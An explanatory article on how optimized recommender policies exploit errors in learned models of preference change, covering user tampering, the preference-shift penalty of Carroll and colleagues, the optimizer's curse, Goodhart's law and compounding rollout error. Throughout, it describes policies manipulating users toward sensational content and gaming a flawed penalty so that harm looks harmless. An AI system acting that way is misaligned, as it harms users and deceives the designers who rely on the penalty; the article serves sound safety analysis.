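# How optimized policies exploit errors in learned models of human preference change

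## What is a learned model of preference change, and how does it become a penalty?

A learned model of preference change predicts how a person's likes and dislikes will change in response to what a computer system shows or tells them. Researchers fit these models to records of past interactions and usually test them on recommender systems, which select the videos, articles or products a person sees on a platform. They build the models because they worry about manipulation. A system that adapts to people over a long period can change what they want as well as serve it. If designers could predict that change before releasing a system, they could penalize the system for it during training.

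Training under this proposal searches for whatever scores well, and an imperfect model can give a high score because it is wrong. Model exploitation occurs when a system does well under the learned model but worse in reality. If the model is meant to predict harm to users, a harmful system can then appear harmless. Direct evidence on the problem comes mainly from simulated users, because logs don't directly show real people's preferences.

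### Why a long horizon can reward changing the user

At each step, a recommender presents a slate, or list of items, and the user picks one. The system's policy is the rule that chooses the next slate based on the interaction so far. Training adjusts the policy to maximize a number called the reward. For a recommender, the reward is engagement, meaning how well the chosen items match the user's current preferences, usually approximated by clicks or viewing time. The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. A myopic policy has a horizon of one, so it maximizes only the current step's reward. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train policies by trial and error, can maximize the total over many steps.

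Platforms have good commercial reasons to look further ahead than the next click. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest moved from short-term signals towards long-term engagement and retention. Their ideal objective is a discounted sum of whether the user comes back within a set time, taken over a whole sequence of recommendations and responses. Return visits are rare, delayed and hard to credit to any one recommendation, so they train on earlier signs that a user may return, such as saving an item or exploring related ones. Pinterest has deployed the result in its home feed, search, related items and notifications. The paper's target is retention, not preference change, but the ideal objective depends on the policy and on what the paper calls user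 dynamics, and these dynamics include any effect the recommendations have on people's tastes.

That dependence creates an incentive to shift users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why long-horizon training can favor such shifts. A platform may hold more content of one kind, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with neutral ones. The slides for the paper's talk show a scale from dry journalism to sensationalized news. If readers of sensational news engage more, a policy with a long horizon can lose some engagement while it moves readers toward sensational news, then recover the loss later.

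*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) calls this user tampering and gives a criterion for it. A trained policy exploits user tampering if it differs in at least one state from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no causal effect on later preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more general formalism, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a set of cognitive states $\theta$ (a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions), a reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state, and a transition rule by which the system's action affects both the next state and the next $\theta$. Since two cognitive states can value the same action differently, the designer has to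 choose which one's reward function to use when evaluating actions, and that choice determines which kinds of influence count as optimal.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure yields a reward of −100 because Bob does not want it, but it changes his preferences, so each later exposure yields 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, roughly as recommenders trained on engagement do, the total reward from influencing him is positive from the third step on. The paper proves a version of this result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible, deterministic change from one to the other. If the highest achievable long-run average reward is greater after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change, given a long enough horizon. Shortening the horizon does not always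 solve the problem, however. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but erodes trust later, so a myopic policy will show it where a more far-sighted one would not.

### From logged choices to a belief about preferences

The 2022 method starts from the observation that any policy will influence users somehow, and that designers should therefore estimate the influence before deployment. To do so they need preferences, which no platform records. Carroll and colleagues write a user's preferences at step $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and each item as a vector $x$ of the same length. Engagement with the chosen item $x_t$ is the inner product

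$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t ,$$

which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The preferences form part of a wider internal state $z_t$, which also contains anything else that governs the person's behavior, for example expectations about what the feed will offer next. The next internal state depends on the present one and on the slate. The method treats the rule for that transition as unknown and never models $z_t$ explicitly.

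Working back from choices to preferences requires a choice model, an assumption about how current preferences turn into observable choices. The authors use the conditional logit model from economics, in which

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t} .$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is item $x$'s share of the slate $s_t$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user chooses the best match. The user nearly always does so when $\beta$ is large, and chooses items in proportion to their share of the slate when $\beta$ is near zero.

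Without this assumption, we would have to infer from the logs both how preferences change and how they produce choices. Baum–Welch, the standard algorithm for learning both together, requires linear dynamics and a hidden state of known dimension, and Carroll and colleagues don't expect either condition to hold for real people. Even with a correct choice model, some ambiguity remains, because different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same distribution of choices. Carroll and colleagues report that this caused no problems in their experiments, which they attribute to the form they chose for the network's output. That result is less reassuring for real people than for a simulation in which preferences are points on a circle.

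With the choice model in place, the learning itself is ordinary supervised learning. A neural network takes in the logged slates $s_{0:t}$ and choices $x_{0:t}$ and outputs a belief, meaning a probability distribution, over the next preferences $u_{t+1}$. The choice model converts that belief and the next slate into a prediction of the next choice:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\, P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}) .$$

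Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices users made. The network never receives true preferences as labels. It learns preference beliefs only because those beliefs, passed through the assumed choice model, reproduce the behavior in the logs. The result is a preference dynamics model, which predicts how preferences change in response to what the system does. These dynamics are implicit in the network's weights.

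The vector $u_t$ also covers less than the everyday word "preference". *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values, and treats all of these, together with the person's beliefs, as hidden variables that a system must infer from behavior, feedback and language. The 2022 vector is closest to short-term wants. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a hidden variable behind momentary behavior, ill suited to representing long-term preferences.

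### Predicting the effect of a policy that nobody has deployed

The network described so far predicts one step ahead, under whatever policy produced the logs. Designers want to know where users would end up after many steps under a new policy $\pi'$. They can estimate this with a rollout, a simulated interaction that feeds the model's predictions back in as input. Algorithm 1 of the 2022 paper starts with a user's $T$ logged steps and continues to a later step $H$ as follows.

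1. The network computes a belief over the user's next preferences from the history so far.
2. The new policy $\pi'$ selects the next slate, also from the history so far.
3. The belief and the slate together give a distribution over choices, and the algorithm draws one choice from it at random.
4. The algorithm appends the slate and the simulated choice to the history, as though they had really occurred, and returns to the start of the loop.

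The algorithm repeats the whole rollout $N$ times and averages the beliefs at each step. Each rollout is like drawing one possible user from the population that fits the logged history, then following that user forward. For a user with no history, the algorithm draws the first choice from the network's belief about a new user.

Language models can fill the same role. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has two profiles. A language model writes the base profile, a first-person psychological sketch, from the user's real history. The second profile evolves with the recommendations the user receives. The language model picks items from successive lists, and its picks carry forward into later cycles. As in the 2022 network, simulated choices shape the preferences that the simulation later assigns to the user.

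A rollout under a new policy needs predictions for histories that the old policies never produced. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how well the training data cover the states and actions that the new policy will bring about. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the network has to generalize here, and hope that a real platform will have run a sufficient variety of policies in the past. This variety helps if the new policy resembles some mixture of past policies, but a policy that training has pushed towards an extreme may not resemble any such mixture.

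### Safe shifts and the distance from them

A designer who can predict a preference shift still needs a way to judge whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues choose a few shifts that designers are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, rather than trying to define bad ones. The further a policy's effects depart from these safe shifts, the more suspect the policy is. The approach resembles a trust region in optimization, which is the area around a known point where one is willing to rely on an approximation.

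Their simplest candidate for a safe shift is no shift, with the user's initial preferences $u_0$ as the baseline throughout. They call this very crude, since people constantly change their minds without interference, and a system that followed this baseline alone would try to keep its users' preferences fixed. The other candidate is the natural preference shift. Ideally, this would be how a person's preferences changed if they could access and digest all content, without a recommender filtering it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the method substitutes a recommender that shows random slates, $\pi^{\mathrm{rnd}}$, and treats the preferences that would develop under it, $u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}$, as natural. The substitution is debatable because a random feed is itself an odd environment, but it does remove the policy's power to steer preferences.

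To measure departure from a safe shift, the method asks how the items chosen under a policy $\pi$ would have looked to the user's safe-shift self:

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\mathrm{safe}}_{0:T}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi - (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\mathrm{safe}} \right] .$$

The first product measures engagement under the user's current preferences. The second measures engagement with the same items under the preferences the user would have had along the safe path. The difference is large when a policy has led people to enjoy things they would otherwise have disliked.

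The paper calls $D$ a distance, but it lacks some properties of one. It is negative whenever the chosen items suit the safe-shift preferences better than the current preferences. It also measures the difference between the two only through how well the chosen items suit each, so an item exactly halfway between them contributes zero, however far apart they are. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace it.

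### The penalized objective

A preference-shift penalty is a term in the training objective that lowers a policy's score when its predicted effect on preferences departs from the safe shift. With the two baselines and weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the objective is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\hat r_t(u_t^\pi)] \;-\; \nu_1 D(u^\pi_{0:T}, u_0) \;-\; \nu_2 D(u^\pi_{0:T}, u^{\mathrm{rnd}}_{0:T}) .$$

(The pseudocode of Algorithm 3 prints the distance with a plus sign, which would reward departures; the derivation that follows it in the appendix subtracts the distance, as here.)

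Write $G_t^{\mathrm{now}}$, $G_t^{\mathrm{start}}$ and $G_t^{\mathrm{nat}}$ for engagement with the item chosen at step $t$ under $\pi$, as judged by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Each distance contains current engagement once with a positive sign, so subtracting the distances removes a share $\nu_1 + \nu_2$ of it:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,G_t^{\mathrm{now}} + \nu_1 G_t^{\mathrm{start}} + \nu_2 G_t^{\mathrm{nat}} \right] .$$

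As long as $\nu_1+\nu_2$ is below one, dividing by $1-\nu_1-\nu_2$ changes the scale and leaves the ranking of policies alone. The objective becomes

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ G_t^{\mathrm{now}} + \nu_1' G_t^{\mathrm{start}} + \nu_2' G_t^{\mathrm{nat}} \right], \qquad \nu_i' = \frac{\nu_i}{1-\nu_1-\nu_2} .$$

The objective therefore adds rewards instead of subtracting a penalty. The policy earns reward for items that please the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally in their experiments ($\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$). They present the sum as a hedge between several rough ideas of what is good for the user.

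In an invented example, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Dry journalism is at 0° and sensational news at 90°. A reader starts at 0° and would drift naturally to 30° under random recommendations. One policy moves the reader to 90° and serves sensational news. Once the reader has settled there, each step earns 1 by current preferences, 0 by initial ones and 0.5 by natural ones, for a total of 1.5. A gentler policy lets the reader drift to 30° and keeps serving dry journalism, which earns 0.866, 1 and 0.866, for a total of 2.732. The penalized objective therefore favors the gentler policy, although engagement alone favors the one that moves the reader to 90°.

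The objective has drawbacks even when every number in it is correct. No list of safe shifts is complete, so the objective also penalizes harmless and beneficial changes, which Carroll and colleagues accept for the sake of caution. Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyze eight possible notions of alignment, one of which uses rewards that follow natural preference shifts. They object that using such a reward means forgoing the chance to help people change for the better beyond what they would have managed unaided. They add that the reward can still encourage undesirable influence, because preferences that develop naturally may favor it. Their analysis assumes that the preference dynamics are known, though they note that in practice these would have to be learned.

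### Where model error enters

In the 2022 method, the same learned networks simulate the users the policy trains on and supply the penalty meant to restrain it. Algorithm 3 generates the training data. At every step of a simulated interaction, it estimates the user's initial, current and natural preferences, lets the policy pick a slate, draws a choice, and computes the penalized reward. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy on many such interactions. The scheme's appeal is that no real person takes part, since experiments with half-trained policies on real users could do the damage the penalty is meant to prevent. But without real users, all three terms of the objective are model outputs, and each can contain errors.

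Each simulated choice is sampled from the network's prediction. It counts toward the engagement term and becomes part of the history on which all later predictions depend. If the network overstates how readily people come to like a certain kind of content, the policy is credited with engagement that real users would not produce.

A second network infers a belief about the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, from later slates and choices. Algorithm 3 recomputes this belief at every step from the history the policy has produced. Under exact inference, this would be harmless on average, because the updated beliefs would average out to the starting belief whatever slates the policy showed. Separately trained networks don't guarantee this. If the logs contain few people whose tastes changed a lot, the network may infer that a user always had a newly acquired taste, and the baseline then drifts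 towards the preferences the policy has induced.

The penalty also needs the user's natural preferences, meaning those the same user would have had under random recommendations. Logs don't contain these, because they record only how each user responded to the recommendations actually shown. Another network therefore predicts how preferences would develop from the user's inferred initial preferences. It learns by reconstructing logged users' actual interactions from their inferred starting points. The random recommender always shows the same uniform mix of content, so for this case the network was trained to output natural preferences directly, without simulating choices. Errors in the starting points still carry over into its predictions. So does missing information, because the method recovers a belief only about initial preferences and not about the rest of the user's internal state. In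 the paper's tests, this network's predictions were somewhat worse than those of the other networks.

Carroll and colleagues warn that the procedure in this last step "can suffer if $\pi'$ induces a strong distribution shift relative to the training data". They say that the forward predictions of Algorithm 1 have the same problem.

Suppose that in the news example, the first policy has moved a reader from 0° to 90°, but the networks estimate both the reader's initial and natural preferences at 60°. The policy's estimated score then rises from 1.5 to 2.732 per step, equal to the gentler policy's score. With any further error in the same direction, the first policy scores higher, and the training signal favors the policy that changes the reader most.

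A wrong choice model would distort all of these estimates, since every network learns about preferences through it. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing candidate choice models by how well they predict choices in logged data held out from training. This check is sensible but limited, because the held-out data comes from users influenced by earlier policies, and a new policy may influence them differently.

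The size of these errors in practice is hard to establish. Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Because they had programmed the users' true dynamics, they could score each policy with both those dynamics (oracle evaluation) and the learned model (estimated evaluation). A platform with real users can run only the estimated evaluation.

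## Why does optimization find the states where the model is wrong?

Oracle and estimated evaluation disagree whenever the learned model is wrong about users. If a policy were chosen without the model, its estimated score could be too high or too low. But training uses the model throughout and keeps changes that raise the estimated score. A change can raise that score by serving users better, or by moving them to states where the model overestimates how well the policy performs.

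### Choosing a high prediction also chooses its error

Write $J(\pi)$ for the score that policy $\pi$ would earn with real users and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the score the model predicts. The difference is the model's error:

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi) .$$

With a preference-shift penalty, the error has two parts. Let $G$ be engagement, $P$ the preference shift that the penalty should measure, $\lambda$ the weight on the penalty, and let hats mark predictions. The predicted score is $\hat G - \lambda \hat P$, so

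$$e(\pi) = (\hat G - G) + \lambda\,(P - \hat P) .$$

A policy can score higher when the model overstates engagement or understates preference shift. Raising $\lambda$ increases the penalty on shifts that the model predicts, but it also increases the incentive to cause shifts that the model misses.

Suppose training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest predicted score, while $\pi^*$ is the policy that would truly do best. Since $\hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi^*)$, rearranging gives

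$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; e(\hat\pi) - e(\pi^*) .$$

The left side is the true value lost by deploying the chosen policy instead of the best one. If that loss is ten points, the model must have overestimated the chosen policy relative to the best one by at least ten points. Only errors that differ between policies can cause this loss, because overestimating every policy by the same amount doesn't change which one is chosen.

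These errors cause trouble even when they have no systematic direction. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even though each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. That difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

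Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, show how much choosing the highest estimate can overstate an option's value. If three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and each additional option raises it by less. Training a policy involves comparing far more than ten candidates, but the estimates for similar policies share most of their errors, and this positive correlation shrinks the effect. In another example, two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they are always identical, in which case it does not overstate the value on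 average.

Real differences between options also reduce the expected disappointment, though less than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures that came from a faulty simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first published. When they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21.

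When a policy wins a search because the model overrates it, the search has selected the error, and repeating the search will select another. If a designer had instead fixed the policy in advance, the error would be bad luck, and the model might well underrate the next policy. One defense is to score the winner with fresh data. In the example of three worthless options, a second, independent set of estimates would put the winner at zero on average. A platform could likewise train the policy on one half of its logs and evaluate it with a model fitted to the other half.

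### Errors that fresh data do not remove

This defense works against noise. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that it fails against bias. They study one-step decisions, in which a model predicts the outcome of each treatment $t$ for a person with characteristics $X$ and a policy assigns the treatments. Let $R(X,t)$ be the predicted outcome minus the true average outcome. Even if the designer uses separate samples for training and evaluation, the expected predicted value of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ is

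$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J(\hat\pi)] = J(\hat\pi) + \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi(t \mid X)\, R(X,t)\right] .$$

If $R$ is pure noise, the second term averages out on a fresh sample. But if the model is biased for certain people and treatments, a second model of the same type, fitted to new data, will have the same biases, and the policy has already learned to send people to the states where those biases occur.

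Their simplest example has one treatment with a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises linearly from zero at dose 0 to a maximum $y_{\max}$ at dose $t_0$, then falls linearly to zero at dose 1. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data with doses assigned uniformly at random, and fits a straight line through the origin. The fitted line slopes upward, so the recommended dose is 1. The predicted benefit at that dose is $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$, but the true benefit is zero.

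If the peak is at $t_0 = 0.99$, the root-mean-square error of the line over all doses is less than 6% of $y_{\max}$, which most analysts would call an excellent fit. The data come from a randomized experiment, and refitting on a new sample gives the same line. But the optimizer recommends the dose where the line is most wrong. At that dose, the model predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit, and the patient gets none.

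Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a cliff at the end of the dose range is artificial. They argue that problems with many variables leave more room for such errors, since the optimizer needs only some combination of person and treatment that the model overrates. To test this under more realistic conditions, they simulated assigning refugees to cities to raise employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard procedure, which fits a model, optimizes the assignment and evaluates it with predicted outcomes, still gave estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee data range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the standard procedure would give estimates of about that size whether or not the gains were real. It does not show that the published gains were illusory, and one of the original research teams has since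 produced estimates that do not rely on predicted outcomes.

### Why the largest errors lie where data are thin

A model learns by reducing its average error over the logs. Let $d_{\log}(s)$ be the share of logged interactions in which the user is in state $s$, $d_\pi(s)$ the corresponding share under a new policy, and $\varepsilon(s)$ the model's error in that state. Training holds down

$$\sum_s d_{\log}(s)\,\varepsilon(s)^2 ,$$

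while the predicted score per interaction is off by

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\varepsilon(s) .$$

A state that appears in one of every thousand logged interactions barely affects the training loss, so training can leave a large error there. If the new policy puts half its users in that state, the same error affects half the score. The ratio $d_\pi(s)/d_{\log}(s)$, here 500, measures how much more the error counts under the new policy than in training.

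*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning policies from fixed logs, describes the task as answering "what if" questions about behavior that differs from the behavior in the data. It attributes the mismatch between training and use to the new policy visiting different states and to the search for a higher score, which itself pushes the policy away from the data. Accuracy on the logged data doesn't guarantee accuracy in other states. Exploration would ordinarily correct such errors, because the policy would try overrated actions and they would fail. A policy trained only on logs or in a learned simulator never gets that correction.

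Thin data cause errors in two ways. With few examples, estimates are noisy. Flexible models such as neural networks also need regularization, which pulls their predictions toward a default to keep them from fitting that noise. Bastani and colleagues describe this as a push towards zero in regions with little data, and they construct a second example in which it alone produces arbitrarily large false gains. They do not discuss penalties, but their argument implies a problem for penalties on predicted preference shifts. A default of zero is often cautious when the model predicts a benefit, but when it predicts a preference shift, zero means that the policy has done no harm. A preference dynamics model that predicts little change wherever its training data contain little change would therefore understate the shifts that the penalty is meant to catch.

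Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it, two of which correspond to the noise problem and the coverage problem. In the *regressional* form, a measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. In the *extremal* form, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The model exploitation discussed here is mainly extremal.

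They describe two ways in which the extremal form arises. In the first, an approximation that was good enough in the observed range fails outside it. A curve may look straight over a short stretch because its higher-order terms are small there, but those terms can dominate further out. In the second, the regime changes, so even a correct description of the observed range stops applying beyond it. Their example is the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. A preference model could fail in either way. It might learn from readers whose tastes drifted a little that each sensational article has the same small effect, and miss that the effect grows with repetition. Or a reader who has adopted a new set of beliefs might respond to the feed by different rules than during the earlier drift.

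*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers regressional failures the easiest to beat, using Bayesian statistics. Smith and Winkler propose the same remedy for the optimizer's curse, which is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation so that surprisingly high estimates move back towards that expectation. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. Past data can supply them for noise around well-observed quantities, but provide little basis for estimating them for people in states that rarely appear in the logs.

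Optimizing a flawed measure more strongly can stop helping or do active harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first outcome a weak Goodhart's law and the second a strong one. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Long tails favor harm because, if very large errors are not too rare, the highest scores come mostly from errors. The result concerns the limit of ever stronger optimization, and nobody knows how errors are distributed in models of real users' preferences. A policy can also do harm when the errors have no long tail.

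### A constructed example: a penalty that overlooks the users it should protect

All the numbers in this example are invented. Users are either moderate or extreme. In the logs, 1% of users start out extreme. Of the 99% who start out moderate, 0.1% become extreme under the old policies. By the end, 1.099% of users are extreme (1% plus 0.099%).

The penalty applies to users whose preferences the policy has changed, so the system has to estimate where each user began. Suppose that its estimator sees only that a user is now extreme. In the logs, the probability that such a user began extreme is

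$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91 .$$

This estimate is correct for the logged population. Of every hundred extreme users in the logs, about 91 were extreme from the start and nine had shifted, so the estimator assigns each extreme user 9% of the full penalty. That is too high for the 91 and too low for the nine, and the errors cancel exactly.

A new policy makes 50% of moderate users extreme. Extreme users become 50.5% of the population, and 98% of them were moderate before the policy shifted them. The estimator still penalizes the policy as if 9% of extreme users had been shifted, because it has learned only what extreme users in the logs were like.

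Suppose each conversion raises engagement by 2 and the penalty for each shifted user is 5. Averaged over all users, the engagement gain is $0.495 \times 2 = 0.99$. The correct penalty is $0.495 \times 5 \approx 2.48$, but the estimated penalty is only $0.505 \times 0.09 \times 5 \approx 0.23$. The predicted net score is therefore +0.76, while the true net score is −1.49. The policy looks better than leaving users alone, although the correct penalty would have ruled it out.

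A heavier penalty could make up for the estimator's error, but a designer would not know how heavy to make it. A penalty of 2 cancels the true gain from converting users, but under the estimator it takes a penalty of about 21.8. A designer who set the penalty at 5, two and a half times what the true numbers require, would believe there was ample margin, even though converting users would still produce a net gain under the estimator.

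The comparison across conversion rates shows how training would arrive at such a policy:

| Moderates converted | Extreme users who were shifted | Predicted net score | True net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% (as in the logs) | 9% | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| 1% | 50% | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| 10% | 91% | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 98% | +0.76 | −1.49 |
| 100% | 99% | +1.53 | −2.97 |

At the logged conversion rate, the predicted and true scores agree. The estimator would therefore appear perfectly calibrated in any test on held-out logs, and several estimators fitted to the same logs would agree with one another. But every additional conversion raises the predicted score by $2 - 0.09 \times 5 \approx 1.55$ and changes the true score by $2 - 5 = -3$. An algorithm that maximizes the predicted score will therefore increase the conversion rate as far as it can. The error lies along the direction of steepest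 predicted improvement, so the algorithm reaches it without having to search for a rare flaw.

Manheim and Garrabrant say their categories often overlap, and this failure fits two of them. It is extremal because users whose preferences have shifted are rare in the logs but common under the new policy. It is also *causal*, meaning that an intervention changes the relationship the measure relies on. Here, extreme preferences were good evidence that a user had started out extreme only while policies converted very few users.

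This result depends on two assumptions, and real systems may not meet either. One is that the simulator predicts the conversions correctly, so that all the error lies in the penalty. A simulator trained on the same thin data might predict that almost nobody converts. Training would then not push the policy toward conversion, because the simulator would show no engagement to gain from it. But the simulator would also fail to reveal when a policy converted people for some other reason.

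The estimator must also have learned nothing about the new slates. The network in Carroll and colleagues' method takes as input the slates and choices so far, so it has more information than the estimator here. It might identify a history full of sensational slates as one that shifts users, or detect that a user's early choices were moderate. If it had fully learned the new policy's effects, it would estimate a 98% chance that an extreme user had shifted, and the penalty would work as intended. But it has to learn those patterns from logs in which only about one user in a thousand shifted.

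### When the penalty keeps the policy near the data

The penalty can also protect against model error. If the logs cover the safe baseline well, the model is probably accurate there. Moving users into states the logs cover poorly then means moving them away from the baseline, which the policy is penalized for as long as the model predicts the shift. This also discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the engagement term. Even if the simulator greatly overstates engagement in some region, the error does no harm if the penalty for moving users there exceeds the predicted gain.

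The simulation by Carroll and colleagues fits this second pattern. They trained two policies inside the learned model, one with the penalty and one without, and scored both on the combined measure of current, initial and natural preferences. The model's estimate was more than double the true value for the policy trained without the penalty, but within 3% of the true value for the penalized policy. This result comes from one simulated population with one set of preference dynamics, but it shows that a penalty computed from an imperfect model does not have to backfire.

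In the constructed example, let $h$ be the probability that the estimator assigns to an extreme user having been shifted. Each additional conversion adds 2 in engagement and subtracts $5h$ in estimated penalty, so the policy gains from converting users if $h$ is below 0.4 and loses if it is above. The estimator assigned a probability of 0.09, far below this threshold. The correct probability was 0.98, but an estimate of 0.5, though badly wrong, would have been high enough to stop the policy from converting users.

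Better coverage could supply that accuracy. Suppose that a tenth of the users in the logs had been in a trial whose slates converted 10% of moderates, while the rest saw slates from the old policies. Shifted users would then make up about 52% of all extreme users in the logs. The estimated penalty for a conversion would be $5 \times 0.52 = 2.6$, and the predicted score would fall with every conversion, so the penalty weight that failed before would now work. But the trial itself would move about 1% of all users into the extreme group, ten times the share that the old policies moved, and penalized training in simulation was supposed to make such experiments unnecessary.

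Random recommendations are a gentler source of data, and Carroll and colleagues use them to define the natural preference shift. Levine and colleagues point out that when a logging policy chooses uniformly at random, no single action lies outside the data. Sequences of actions can still be missing. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the trained policy chooses among six kinds of slate, and each logged interaction lasts ten steps. A logger choosing uniformly among the six kinds would show one particular kind at all ten steps to about one user in 60 million. The penalty depends on both the natural baseline and the effect of the policy's feed, but such logs would describe only the baseline well and would contain almost nothing about the effect of a feed that never varies.

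Whether optimization finds an error also depends on how training searches for policies. Suppose that at distance $x$ from well-covered states the model overstates engagement by $x^2$, while the estimated penalty is $2x$ and nothing else differs between policies. Close to the data the penalty is larger than the error, so training that starts there and changes the policy in small steps will move it back toward the data. Beyond $x = 2$ the error is larger, and a search that could jump that far would find a policy with a better predicted score. Carroll and colleagues train with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Such small steps can leave distant errors undiscovered, but they offered no protection in the example of the extreme users, where the predicted score rose from the first conversion.

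Levine and colleagues describe a different approach, often used in offline reinforcement learning, that limits how far the new policy's actions may depart from those of the logging policy. This in turn limits how far the visited states can shift. Computing the new policy's action probabilities requires no predictions about users, although the logging policy's probabilities may need to be estimated. A preference-shift penalty instead measures distance in predicted preferences, so it can fail where the model wrongly predicts the preferences of users who have changed.

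For the penalty to protect users, the model must do more than predict well at the baseline. It must also detect enough of the change as users begin to move away from the baseline, and the estimated penalty for that change must exceed the engagement the policy expects to gain. If the logs contain few people who have moved in that direction, designers have little evidence about whether either condition holds.

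## How do errors grow over a long simulated interaction?

A model can make wrong predictions about a user in states its training data barely covers, even when it starts from a correct description of that user. In a rollout, the description is usually wrong too, because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next, and a small early mistake carries into the input for every later one. Researchers call this compounding error, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists it among the open challenges for learned simulators.

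### How a small mistake feeds itself

In the method of Carroll and colleagues, the network estimates a reader's preferences from simulated choices, so an error in one step affects later steps. If the network slightly overestimates the chance that a reader will pick a sensational article, the simulated history will contain too many of these picks. The network then estimates a stronger taste for sensational news, which makes the next such pick even more likely. A rollout contains no real choices after its starting point, so it has nothing to correct this estimate, whereas in a deployed system the reader's actual choices would.

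Averaging many rollouts cancels out random variation between them, but not the network's bias, because every rollout uses the same network.

### A bound on the growth

Suppose a reader's preference lies on a scale from 0 (dry journalism) to 1 (sensational news). Let $x_t$ be the real preference at step $t$, $\hat x_t$ the preference in the rollout, and $e_t = |\hat x_t - x_t|$ the error. Let $f$ be the true rule that turns one preference into the next under a given slate, and $\hat f$ the learned rule.

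The bound needs two assumptions. A single prediction from a correct starting point is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. And if two preferences are a distance $d$ apart, the learned rule turns them into preferences at most $L \cdot d$ apart, where $L$ is the rule's Lipschitz constant. Adding and subtracting $\hat f(x_t)$ then gives

$$e_{t+1} = |\hat f(\hat x_t) - f(x_t)| \le |\hat f(\hat x_t) - \hat f(x_t)| + |\hat f(x_t) - f(x_t)| \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon .$$

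The term $L\,e_t$ is the old error carried forward, and $\varepsilon$ is the new error from this step. If the rollout starts from the correct preference, the error after $n$ steps is at most

$$e_n \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) .$$

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this result for random transitions. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. They also show that $L$ can be the smaller of the learned rule's constant and the true rule's constant. The bound is tight for deterministic, linear transitions, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

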